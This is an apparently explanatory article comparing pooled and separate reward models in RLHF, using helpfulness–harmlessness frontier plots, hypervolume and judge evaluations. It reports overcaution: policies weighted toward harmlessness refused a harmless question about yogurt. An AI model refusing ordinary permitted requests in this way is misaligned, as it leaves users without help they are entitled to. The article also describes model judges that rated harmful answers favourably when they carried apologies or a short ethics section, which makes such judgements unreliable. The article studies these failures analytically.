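# Measuring helpfulness–harmlessness frontiers to compare separate and pooled reward models

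## Pooled reward models, separate reward models and the frontier plot

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that it writes responses people prefer. Developers ask people to read a prompt and two responses and pick the response they prefer. They use these choices to train a reward model, a network that scores responses, to predict which of two responses people will prefer. Then they train the language model, which researchers call the policy at this stage, to write responses that score highly.

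Developers often collect comparisons on two criteria, because an assistant should do what its users ask (helpfulness) and should not help them hurt anyone (harmlessness). They can fit one pooled reward model to all the comparisons, or fit a separate reward model for each criterion and combine the two scores while the policy trains. To compare these designs, researchers plot the harmlessness of the finished policies against their helpfulness and check which design's policies lie further out.

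### From comparisons to a trained policy

Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If $R(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, the chance that a person prefers response A to response B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(R(x,A) - R(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. During training the network sees the winning response $y_w$ and the losing response $y_l$ of each comparison, and adjusts its parameters to lower the loss

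$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

The loss is 0.13 when the reward model scores the response people chose two points above the one they rejected, and 2.13 when it scores the rejected response two points higher, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes no prediction, and a score of zero has no meaning of its own. The typical gap between scores depends on how consistent the labels were, so two reward models fitted to different comparisons have no common unit. Anyone who wants to add their scores has to rescale them first. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (Xie, Ban and colleagues, 2026) does this by normalising each criterion's scores with their mean and variance.

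With a reward model in hand, the developer samples prompts, lets the policy answer them, scores the answers and shifts the policy towards whatever scored well. The reward is usually the score minus a penalty:

$$r = R(x,y) - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ is the model it started from, and the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy has moved from $\pi_0$. To estimate it, the developer samples a response from the policy, adds up the log-probabilities each model assigns to its tokens, and subtracts the starting model's total from the policy's. The estimate is zero when the models are identical and grows when the policy favours text that the starting model would rarely write. Developers add the penalty because a reward model is reliable only on text that resembles its training data. A policy that strays far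 from that data may repeat itself, switch languages or fill its responses with special characters while its scores keep rising. Most RLHF implementations still used a KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

The penalty's effect varies a good deal. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic set $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}$ to 0.001. Their KL divergence typically stayed below 100, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 from the reward, and they suspected it was unnecessary. They also found that the reward rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence for much of training. A policy's scores therefore depend on how far training moved it from its starting point as well as on the reward model used.

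### One prompt, two verdicts

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks for help in becoming a serial killer. One response refuses, and the other starts to explain the planning and state of mind required. The explanation ranks higher on helpfulness because it does more of what the user asked, but the refusal ranks higher on harmlessness.

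Suppose a pooled reward model is trained on both labels for this pair. The harmlessness label ranks the refusal above the detailed answer, and the helpfulness label ranks it below. The total loss is lowest when the two scores are equal, so the model gives refusing the same reward as coaching a murderer. If developers include three harmlessness labels for every helpfulness label, the best fit gives the refusal a 75% chance of being preferred, which corresponds to a score lead of about 1.1 points. The mixing ratio, meaning the share of each kind of comparison in the pooled training set, therefore sets the trade-off on this prompt before the policy generates any text.

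Separate reward models preserve the disagreement between helpfulness and harmlessness. Suppose the helpfulness model scores the detailed answer two points above the refusal, and the harmlessness model scores the refusal three points above the detailed answer. With weights of 0.5 each, the refusal leads by half a point. With weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, the detailed answer leads by half a point. The developer can choose the weights after both reward models are trained, and can change them without retraining either model.

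### The designs

A reward model is normally a language model whose last layer has been replaced with a small "head" that outputs a single number. The pooled design uses one such network with one head. Developers can shift its balance between helpfulness and harmlessness by changing the mixing ratio or by weighting the losses. Bai and colleagues tried both, and their weighted loss was the helpfulness loss plus 1 to 10 times the harmlessness loss.

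The simplest separate design uses one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and trains the policy on a weighted sum of their scores, $w R_{\text{help}} + (1-w) R_{\text{harmless}}$. A variant replaces the harmlessness model with a cost model, which gives harmful responses positive scores and safe ones negative scores. Dai and colleagues did this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry loss that uses a label of harmful or safe to push each response's score to the correct side of zero. Because zero then separates harmful responses from safe ones, developers can cap the average cost instead of choosing a weight.

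Two intermediate designs use one network but keep separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the first, the network has two heads, each trained on comparisons for its own criterion. In the second, it has one head, and the input includes an instruction naming the criterion to apply, so scoring a response on both takes two passes. Xie and colleagues mention a recent relative of these designs, UniARM (2026), which models several criteria in one reward model to avoid keeping a network for each. The intermediate designs can help explain why a pair of networks beats a pooled model. The reason could be that the pair has twice the parameters, but if a two-headed network did as well as the pair, that would suggest the separate scores were the reason.

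### Two sources of comparisons

Much of the evidence comes from two public datasets, and they differ in a way that affects what pooling does.

Bai and colleagues built Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset from conversations between crowdworkers and language models. At each turn, the worker saw two responses and chose one. Workers on the helpfulness task asked for advice or for help with some piece of text, and picked the more helpful and honest response. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* response, so the other response counts as the preferred one. The base set has 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds, which used stronger models, added 74,000 on helpfulness and 2,000 on harmlessness. Pooling the whole collection as it stands gives a mixture that is nearly three-quarters helpfulness comparisons.

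Because the chosen response continued the conversation, the harmlessness dialogues drift towards worse behaviour. They contain many examples of what to avoid but few thoughtful replies to harmful requests. Bai and colleagues thought this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to collect such data differently.

For *PKU-SafeRLHF*, a dataset from Peking University (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), crowdworkers ranked the same pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The dataset began with 44,600 prompts. Language models wrote most of them, covering one category of harm at a time at several levels of severity. Three Llama-family models then generated varied responses, which yielded 265,000 question–answer pairs. The 28 crowdworkers, assisted by AI labelling, marked responses for 19 categories of harm. Besides the separate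 rankings, they gave a single overall preference that weighed helpfulness and harmlessness together. The dataset contains 166,800 preference comparisons in all.

HH-RLHF uses different prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness, so no pair has two opposite labels. A pooled model can match nearly all the labels by identifying the kind of conversation and applying the matching standard, and Bai and colleagues suggest that their pooled models may do roughly that. PKU-SafeRLHF labels each pair on both criteria. When the two labels disagree, as they would in the example of the would-be serial killer, a pooled model has no way to determine from the text which one to predict. Using the overall preference avoids the contradiction, but that preference is a third judgement, so a reward model trained on it learns from different labels than one trained on the two criteria pooled.

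The word "helpfulness" also shifts between the datasets. In HH-RLHF it mostly describes service on ordinary requests. In PKU-SafeRLHF, where so many prompts invite harm, a workable plan for a crime earns credit for helpfulness, and a policy loses some of that credit whenever it refuses something it ought to refuse. A steep trade-off on such prompts is partly built into the labels. (Over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous, needs tests of its own.)

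### Reading the plot

A frontier plot has helpfulness on one axis and harmlessness on the other, with better results further up and to the right. Each trained policy appears as one operating point, usually its average scores over a set of test prompts. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier.

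In a hypothetical example, developers train policies P, Q and R with separate reward models at three different weights, and policy S with a pooled reward model.

| Policy | Reward design | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Separate | 2 | 8 |
| Q | Separate | 5 | 6 |
| R | Separate | 8 | 2 |
| S | Pooled | 4 | 5 |

Q dominates S. None of P, Q and R dominates another, since each gives up some of one quality for more of the other, so these three form the frontier. This doesn't yet show that pooling is the worse design, because S is only one point on pooling's own curve. A different mixing ratio might have produced a pooled policy at (6, 7), which would dominate Q.

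If S were at (7, 3) instead, no trained policy would dominate it any more, but it would fall just below a straight line from Q to R, which passes through 3.3 at a helpfulness of 7. A reader who trusts the line would call the pooled policy worse, but the line only connects two points and doesn't show that any policy can achieve the scores between them.

The number of points on a curve depends on how much training each point requires. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note that the standard weighted-sum method needs a new training run and a new copy of the model for every weighting. Newer methods, including theirs, train one policy that reads the desired balance in its prompt ("Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful"). Xie and colleagues could trace each curve at 11 weightings with such a policy. A pooled curve takes more training in one respect, because each new mixing ratio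 requires a new reward model as well as a new policy. This makes it tempting to compare a single pooled point with a whole curve from separate reward models.

A policy that maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, with both weights positive, is guaranteed to lie on the frontier, because any policy that beat it on one score without losing on the other would have a higher sum. But some policies on the frontier don't maximise any weighted sum. If S is moved back to (4, 5) and Q is removed, S is on the frontier, but no weighting would select it. At equal weights, P and R both total 5 while S totals 4.5, and any other weighting favours P or R by more. Maximising a weighted sum therefore misses the places where a frontier bends inward. The guarantee also applies only to the reward models' own scores and assumes perfect training, whereas the plot may show judgments by people or another model.

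To compare whole curves, researchers often reduce each one to its hypervolume. In two dimensions, this is the area that a set of points dominates, measured from a fixed reference point at the lower left, with overlaps counted once. From a reference point of (0, 0), policies P, Q and R cover 16 + 18 + 6 = 40 units. S adds nothing at (4, 5), because Q's rectangle already contains it, but adds two units at (7, 3).

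If one set of policies dominates another, its hypervolume is always higher. *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020), a survey of the measure, describes this property as unique to indicators of this family. But a set with a higher hypervolume doesn't necessarily dominate the other. *APEX* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, also warns that the reference point affects how hypervolume should be read. Among the invented policies, Q alone covers 30 units from (0, 0), while P and R together cover 28. From (−2, −2), Q covers 56 and the pair covers 64, so changing the reference point reverses the ranking even though the policies stay the same.

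Published hypervolumes also need to be compared with care. Xie and colleagues report values from 1.13 to 2.70 for four methods on PKU-SafeRLHF data, and from 0.46 to 1.98 for the same methods on HH-RLHF data. The methods can be ranked within each dataset, but the values can't be compared across datasets because the starting models, prompts and scoring models all differ. The results also provide no evidence about pooling, since none of the four methods used a pooled reward model.

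Testing pooling requires plotting a curve for each design on the same axes and checking whether the curve from separate reward models lies outside the curve from a pooled one when everything else is equal.

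## When one reward model could do as well as two

Whether pooling loses anything depends first on whether people judge helpfulness and harmlessness on different prompts or on the same pairs of responses.

### Different prompts for each criterion

Suppose that helpfulness labels cover only ordinary requests and harmlessness labels cover only requests that invite harm, roughly as in HH-RLHF, and that the text of a prompt shows which kind it is. The pooled loss is then a sum of two parts with no prompts in common. A large enough network can lower each part as far as a separate model could, by scoring responses to ordinary requests for helpfulness and responses to dangerous ones for harmlessness. The mixing ratio doesn't affect which scores minimize the loss. For example, tripling the harmlessness comparisons triples the weight of their part, but the same scores still minimize the sum.

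*Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023), a theoretical study of networks that learn several tasks at once, contains a similar result. If the network is wide enough, one solution is best for every task, and any weighting of the losses can reach it. In a narrower network, the tasks compete for capacity. Any advantage of separate reward models on data like HH-RLHF might therefore shrink as the models get bigger.

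Using separate reward models can even be a risk here. A weighted sum applies both scores to every prompt, so the harmlessness model also has to score answers to ordinary requests, where it has little or no training data. When Lee and colleagues put most of the weight on a harmlessness model fitted to HH-RLHF, their policies refused harmless questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. That model gave the refusals high scores, while a second harmlessness model, not used in training, gave them low ones. A pooled model would have learned from helpfulness labels how to score answers to such a question. If a researcher measures helpfulness on ordinary prompts and harmlessness on dangerous ones, the pooled model rewards exactly what each axis measures, and the weighted sum may do worse.

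The weak point is the assumption that the network can tell the two kinds of prompt apart. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into a harmful answer, are designed to make this difficult. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, fitted three reward models to HH-RLHF data, one to the helpfulness comparisons, one to the harmlessness comparisons and one to both. They then had each model score a safe and a harmful response to each of a set of jailbreak prompts. The pooled model scored the harmful response higher on 25.1% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for the harmlessness model and 52.4% for the helpfulness model. On ordinary helpfulness comparisons, the pooled model picked the response people chose 68.2% of the time, the helpfulness model 72.6% and the harmlessness model 49.5%, which is no better than guessing.

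Pooling lowered helpfulness accuracy by 4.4 points on prompts where, in theory, a large enough model should lose no accuracy. The jailbreak figures are harder to interpret because Siththaranjan and colleagues did not test a weighted sum of the two single-criterion models, and the helpfulness model in that sum would have favoured the harmful response on about half the prompts.

### Two labels on the same pair

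In PKU-SafeRLHF and its predecessor, *BeaverTails* (2023), people judged the same pairs on both criteria. Let $p_{\text{help}}$ be the probability that someone judging helpfulness prefers response A to response B, and $p_{\text{harm}}$ the probability that someone judging harmlessness prefers A. If a share $m$ of the labels concerns helpfulness, A wins a fraction

$$q = m\,p_{\text{help}} + (1-m)\,p_{\text{harm}}$$

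of all the labels. The network receives the text and the winner but not the criterion, so $q$ is all it can learn about this pair. Write $d$ for A's score lead over B. The expected loss is

$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\big(1-\sigma(d)\big),$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - q$. The loss is lowest where the slope is zero, which gives

$$d_{\text{pooled}} = \log\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Separate models each fit their own probability, and the weighted sum then averages the two scores:

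$$d_{\text{separate}} = w\log\frac{p_{\text{help}}}{1-p_{\text{help}}} + (1-w)\log\frac{p_{\text{harm}}}{1-p_{\text{harm}}}.$$

Pooling averages the probabilities and turns the result into a score. The separate design turns each probability into a score and averages afterwards.

Let A be a detailed answer to a dangerous request and B a refusal. Suppose A beats B on helpfulness with probability 0.9 and on harmlessness with probability 0.05.

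| Share of labels (pooled) or weight (separate) on helpfulness | Averaged probability that A wins | Pooled score gap | Separate score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | −2.94 | −2.94 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 | −1.03 | −1.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | −0.10 | −0.37 |
| 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

Both gaps vary continuously from −2.94 to 2.20, so for any weight a developer chooses, some mixing ratio would have produced the same gap. On a single pair, the only disadvantage of pooling is that it is less convenient.

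Problems arise when the same ratio has to be used for many pairs. Suppose a request is more serious, and people judging harmlessness prefer the detailed answer once in 1,000 times instead of once in 20. The pooled gap with equal shares moves from −0.10 to −0.20, while the separate gap with equal weights moves from −0.37 to −2.35. The pooled gap changes little because a probability of 0.05 can fall by at most 0.05.

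Suppose the developer wants a policy that answers the milder request and refuses the more serious one. With separate models, any helpfulness weight from 0.58 to 0.75 gives the right ranking for both pairs. With pooling, the share of helpfulness labels has to fall between about 53% and 55.5%, and even then both score gaps stay below 0.1, so the training signal is very weak.

With three or more responses to a prompt, often no set of scores fits the averaged probabilities exactly, so the network can only approximate them. Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with unlimited data and every pair equally likely to come up, the pooled model ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here means a response's average chance of beating another one. This rule tends to underweight extreme judgements, as in the example. They also proved that no method can always recover people's average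 utilities from comparisons if the criterion behind each comparison is hidden. A record of which criterion each label belongs to protects the separate design from this problem. A single network can keep the same record if it has two heads or receives the criterion in an instruction.

In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) found that pooling labels from people who weigh the criteria differently averages their weights, so an equal mixture would be equivalent to equal weights. But their derivation adds up the labellers' reward functions, whereas pooled training fits one function to the labellers' mixed choices. In the table, the two approaches give −0.37 and −0.10.

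The discrepancy may be small with ordinary crowdworker labels. In *BeaverTails*, workers agreed on 62.39% of helpfulness preferences and 60.91% of harmlessness preferences. If every pair were equally hard, these rates would imply that the more popular response wins with probability about 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.73 on harmlessness. For a pair in full conflict, where response A wins with probability 0.75 on helpfulness and 0.27 on harmlessness, the pooled and separate gaps never differ by more than 0.05 at the same setting. Near 0.5, a score changes almost in proportion to its probability, so the order of averaging hardly matters. Real pairs vary in difficulty, and the damage from pooling should be concentrated in the clear-cut ones.

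### The best policy for a given reward

A score gap matters only through what it does to the policy. For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\Big[R(y) - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\Big].$$

Define a "tilted" version of the starting model,

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}},$$

where $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging gives $R(y) = \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log Z$. Substituting this for $R$ turns the objective into

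$$\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log Z - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is at most zero, with equality only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the starting policy times the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty strength. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) showed in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and KL divergence must end up close to this optimal policy.

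If the starting model is equally likely to write the detailed answer and the refusal, the formula implies that a score gap of $d$ gives the best policy odds of $e^{d/\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ for the detailed answer over the refusal. With a penalty strength of 0.1 and equal shares or weights, the policy writes the refusal rather than the detailed answer 73% of the time under the pooled gap of −0.10, and 98% of the time under the separate gap of −0.37. Part of that difference is due to scale, since a weaker penalty would bring the pooled policy to 98% on this pair too. Training two designs with the same penalty strength does not give them the same KL divergence.

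Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the optimal policy, because the constant cancels against $Z$. Zhong and colleagues used this to show that the scores of several reward models can validly be added, even though each model's zero point is arbitrary on every prompt. The constants don't cancel under non-linear rules, so Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, measure each score relative to that of a reference response before applying their log-sigmoid combination.

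### Why fixed weights can reach the whole frontier

In the previous section's invented example, no weighted sum could select S at (4, 5) over both P at (2, 8) and R at (8, 2). This is not a problem if the developer can also mix policies, because choosing between P and R by coin toss for each prompt gives average scores of (5, 5), which dominates S.

The same argument works for any two policies $\pi_a$ and $\pi_b$ whose KL divergence from the starting model is at most some budget $K$. Consider the mixture $\pi_t = t\pi_a + (1-t)\pi_b$, and write $J(\pi)$ for a policy's pair of expected scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. Expected scores average exactly:

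$$J(\pi_t) = t\,J(\pi_a) + (1-t)\,J(\pi_b).$$

KL divergence is convex, so mixing can't raise it above the average:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_t\|\pi_0) \le t\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_a\|\pi_0) + (1-t)\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_b\|\pi_0) \le K.$$

The mixture stays within the budget, and every point on the straight line between two reachable points is also reachable. This means the reachable set is convex, so its frontier has no inward bends. Each point on the frontier lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side, and the slope of that line gives a pair of weights for which the point has the highest weighted sum. Sweeping a fixed weight from 0 to 1 therefore covers the entire frontier.

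Zhong and colleagues gave a version of this proof in which each objective already includes its KL penalty. They treated the penalised objectives as averaging exactly, but only the expected scores do. The mixture's penalty is at most the average of the individual penalties, so the mixture does at least as well as their equation requires, and their conclusion still holds.

This predicts that when the two separate reward models score the finished policies at equal KL divergence, the policies trained on weighted sums of the two scores make up the whole frontier. A pooled policy can be on it only if its reward equals some weighted sum of the same scores, up to a change of scale and a constant for each prompt. When pairs carry two labels, the pooled reward usually does not have this form, so the pooled policy should fall inside the frontier, perhaps only slightly. The prediction is nearly circular,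 though, because the axes are the same scores that the separate design maximises. Human judges, or any other scorer, could rank the two designs in the opposite order.

### What adaptive weighting can add

Some methods change the reward weights while the policy trains. Safe RLHF does this to keep the average cost (its measure of harmfulness) under a cap. The usual way to solve this constrained problem is to add the harmlessness score, multiplied by $\mu$, to the reward and adjust $\mu$ until the policy meets the cap.

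*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proves that finding the right multiplier solves the constrained Safe RLHF problem, provided that some policy satisfies the cap. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (2026) adds that the best policy under such a constraint is unique, and that the best policy for any fixed multiplier has the tilted form derived above. In the ideal case, then, some fixed weight would have produced the same policy as an adaptive one, and adapting the weight is a way to find that fixed value.

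*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) proposes finding the multiplier before training starts. The best achievable value at each multiplier is $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}\log Z$ averaged over prompts, and $Z$ depends only on the starting model and the scores. A developer can estimate this value from the starting model's responses, pick the multiplier, and then train once with the multiplier fixed. The estimate may not need many samples. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), estimates of the best trade-off between a reward and KL divergence settled at about 1,000 samples per prompt, while estimates from 10 or 100 samples understated the achievable reward.

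Changing the multiplier also changes the effective KL penalty. The objective $R_{\text{help}} + \mu R_{\text{harmless}} - \lambda_{\mathrm{KL}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ equals $1+\mu$ times a weighted-sum objective with helpfulness weight $1/(1+\mu)$ and penalty strength $\lambda_{\mathrm{KL}}/(1+\mu)$. At $\mu = 2$, helpfulness has a weight of one third and the penalty is a third of its nominal strength. Unless a method rescales the total reward, raising the multiplier lets the policy move further from its starting point, and a gain over fixed weights may come from that extra movement.

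*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) reports a large gain from adapting the multiplier. The experiment took a model trained with a fixed multiplier of 2 and trained it with an adaptive multiplier for 20 more steps, which took less than an hour. Because the model also received additional training, and that training used scores from a published cost model, the gain is weak evidence that a fixed multiplier could not have done as well.

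### Where the argument breaks down

The proof covers all possible policies, but a developer can use only those that a given network can express and training can find. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) relied on this difference in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*. They argued that a network's expected scores depend on its parameters in a highly non-linear way, so no single fixed weighting can find the best trade-offs. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which concerns models that write database queries, gives a bound on the gap between a constrained problem and its weighted version. The gap depends mainly on how closely the network's policies cover the full set, and it vanishes when the coverage is complete. A developer could also restore convexity by tossing a coin to decide which of two trained models handles each request. This means keeping both models,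 and a good average harmlessness score might then hide the fact that the combined system answers half of all dangerous requests.

In their main experiments, Lu and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, and compared three fixed weightings with weights that changed during training. One adaptive method, which gave extra reward whenever a checkpoint enlarged the hypervolume, had mixed results. Under one training algorithm, with the weights favouring accuracy, average accuracy along the frontier rose from 78.9% to 80.5%, and brevity and clarity also improved. With balanced weights, responses became shorter, but accuracy fell from 79.8% to 78.8% and clarity also fell. Three fixed weightings are too few to show that the adaptive runs reached trade-offs that no fixed weighting could. Lu and colleagues also observed that some objectives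 stop improving early but keep receiving a full share of the updates. This is a reason to expect adaptive weights to speed up training, whatever the shape of the frontier.

Imperfect optimisation also affects adaptive methods. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that practical algorithms alternate between approximately improving the policy and slightly adjusting the multiplier. A run that stops partway is not guaranteed to lie on the frontier. Lee and colleagues point out that even with perfect training, evenly spaced weights can give very unevenly spaced points, so a sweep of 11 weights may miss a stretch of the curve that a twelfth would have covered.

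Errors in the reward model are probably the most serious problem, because the exponential magnifies them. At a penalty strength of 0.1, overrating a response by half a point multiplies its odds by about 150. It isn't clear from theory which design these errors affect more. When the criteria have different prompts, each separate model learns from only part of the labels, and the weighted sum includes the errors of both models. The pooled model learns from every label, but on conflicting pairs it is trained toward an average that matches neither criterion.

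### How often the criteria conflict in practice

If helpfulness and harmlessness usually favoured the same response, the choice between one reward model and two wouldn't matter much. In October 2026, Lee and colleagues measured how often they do by generating responses to test prompts with a model they had not yet trained for either criterion. They scored every response with a helpfulness model and a harmlessness model, then counted how often the two models put a pair of responses in the same order. Two unrelated scores would agree on half the pairs.

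| Dataset | Criteria | Pairs ordered alike | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour, helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour, helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit summaries | Summary quality, faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

The two reward models disagreed on about 74% of pairs, so a response that scored higher on one criterion usually scored lower on the other. For summaries, where agreement was close to chance, Lee and colleagues found little trade-off between the criteria for any method to reveal.

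The 74% figure reflects the two reward models used as much as it reflects helpfulness and harmlessness. Both were fairly small networks based on GPT-2 and trained on HH-RLHF. The same two models scored both datasets, so the near-identical figures are not independent confirmation. The harmlessness model also rewarded refusing the yogurt question, and every such refusal counts as a conflict, although a person would see none. Lee and colleagues also do not say whether the two responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If some pairs contain responses to different prompts, the arbitrary constants in the scores will have affected the count.

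A November 2026 experiment produced a lower figure, even though its method should favour conflicting pairs. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that chooses which pairs to label and on which criterion. It favours labels likely to contradict the policy's current preference, and when the criteria conflict on a pair, the policy must contradict at least one of them. Only 50–60% of the pairs it selected on PKU-SafeRLHF were in conflict, again as judged by reward models. A random sample would presumably contain a smaller share.

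When Vu and colleagues excluded conflicting pairs and spent the same labelling budget on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset, so conflicting pairs carry useful information. But neither study reports how lopsided the conflicts were. A pair at 0.75 and 0.27 counts as one disagreement, and so does a pair at 0.9 and 0.001, but pooling does almost no damage to the first and removes most of the harmlessness signal from the second.

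## How helpfulness and harmlessness are scored

The scores on a frontier plot can come from people, a language model judge, a reward model or a safety classifier. These evaluators differ a lot in cost and make different mistakes, some of which could favour one reward design over another.

### Human raters

Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to chat with two models at once and counted how often each model's response won. They converted the win rates into Elo scores, a rating system from chess, with separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. If policy A's score is $\Delta$ points above policy B's, A should win a fraction

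$$p = \frac{1}{1+10^{-\Delta/400}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Bai and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, so their $\Delta$ is the rival's lead. In one test, crowdworkers preferred an Anthropic model to professional writers about 57% of the time, which gives the model a lead of $400\log_{10}(0.57/0.43)$, or about 49 Elo points. An Elo score is a Bradley–Terry score in different units. About 174 Elo points equal one point of reward, so this lead is about 0.28 on a reward model's scale.

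Elo scores have no natural zero, so scores from two studies are comparable only if the studies share an opponent. The formula also assumes that score differences add. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, each difference is 191 points, and A should beat C 90% of the time. Real raters' preferences may not follow this pattern, especially when A and C are good at different things.

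Human comparisons are slow and expensive, which limits how precise the scores can be. With 500 comparisons, a 57% win rate has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 53% to 61%, or an advantage of about 20 to 80 Elo points. Measuring a frontier requires comparisons like these for both helpfulness and harmlessness at every operating point.

Raters also disagree. On about 320 samples, Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers chose the same response about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If every pair has a better response, and both groups find it equally often and make independent errors, 63% agreement means that each group is right about 75% of the time. A policy that always wrote the better response would then win only about 75% of its comparisons, a lead of about 195 points. Such random errors shrink every gap without favouring either reward design.

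Systematic errors are worse than random ones because collecting more comparisons doesn't remove them. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful but did not expect them to check facts. The workers often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. A helpfulness score based on their choices partly measures how well sourced a response looks.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model prompted to choose which of two responses is more helpful or less harmful. Wang and colleagues used a version of Google's PaLM 2, which they prompted to compare the two responses in one sentence and then choose one. They ran it with the responses in both orders, sampled eight answers for each order, and took the majority.

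Swapping the order guards against position bias, the tendency to favour whichever response comes first or second. If a judge always picks the second response, swapping the order gives each policy half the votes, so a false win becomes a tie. Swapping requires extra calls to the judge. Scoring 11 operating points on 500 prompts and two criteria with Wang and colleagues' procedure would take 176,000 judgements, which is feasible for a model but not for most human panels.

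In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) tested how well language models judge safety. Three trained annotators labelled each of 2,303 pairs of responses on subjects such as self-harm and misinformation. Eleven models from the GPT-4, Claude 3, Llama 3, Mistral and Command R families agreed with the annotators' majority on 62–71% of pairs. None reached 60% on self-harm.

The researchers then paired each response with a copy of itself that opened with an apology for being unable to answer. Nothing else changed, so the right verdict was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, while Command R clearly favored the original. In a more realistic test, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant compared two models after adding the apology to all of one model's responses. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, this raised that model's win rate by 15 points, enough to turn an even contest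 into a lead of about 108 Elo points. Changing the order of the responses had a larger effect, up to 29 points with Claude 3 Haiku. Wordier phrasing made almost no difference, and a made-up citation lowered the win rate by up to 8 points.

For comparing reward designs, the apology bias is probably the more worrying of these. Researchers can cancel much of the position bias by swapping the order of the answers, but apologies are part of what harmlessness training teaches. A policy that apologises and then gives a harmful answer could outscore one that gives the same answer without apologising. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a similar error. A user asked in Telugu how to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the spokesperson's permission. One model listed the steps, and the judge accepted the answer because it ended with a short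 section on ethics.

A judge can agree closely with people and still be misled by surface features such as apologies. If most of the safe responses in a test set contain an apology, a judge can match the human labels just by detecting apologies. Among Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's judges, those that agreed more with people were not reliably better at resisting such features.

Majority votes help when the judges have different biases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant combined three judges, two of which had opposite position biases, and the panel beat most single judges on both human agreement and robustness, though it was still sensitive to apologies and order. Asking one judge several times helps less. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) used three equivalent wordings of the same judging prompt and measured their agreement using Cohen's kappa, which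 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The average was 0.747, but the three wordings may share systematic errors.

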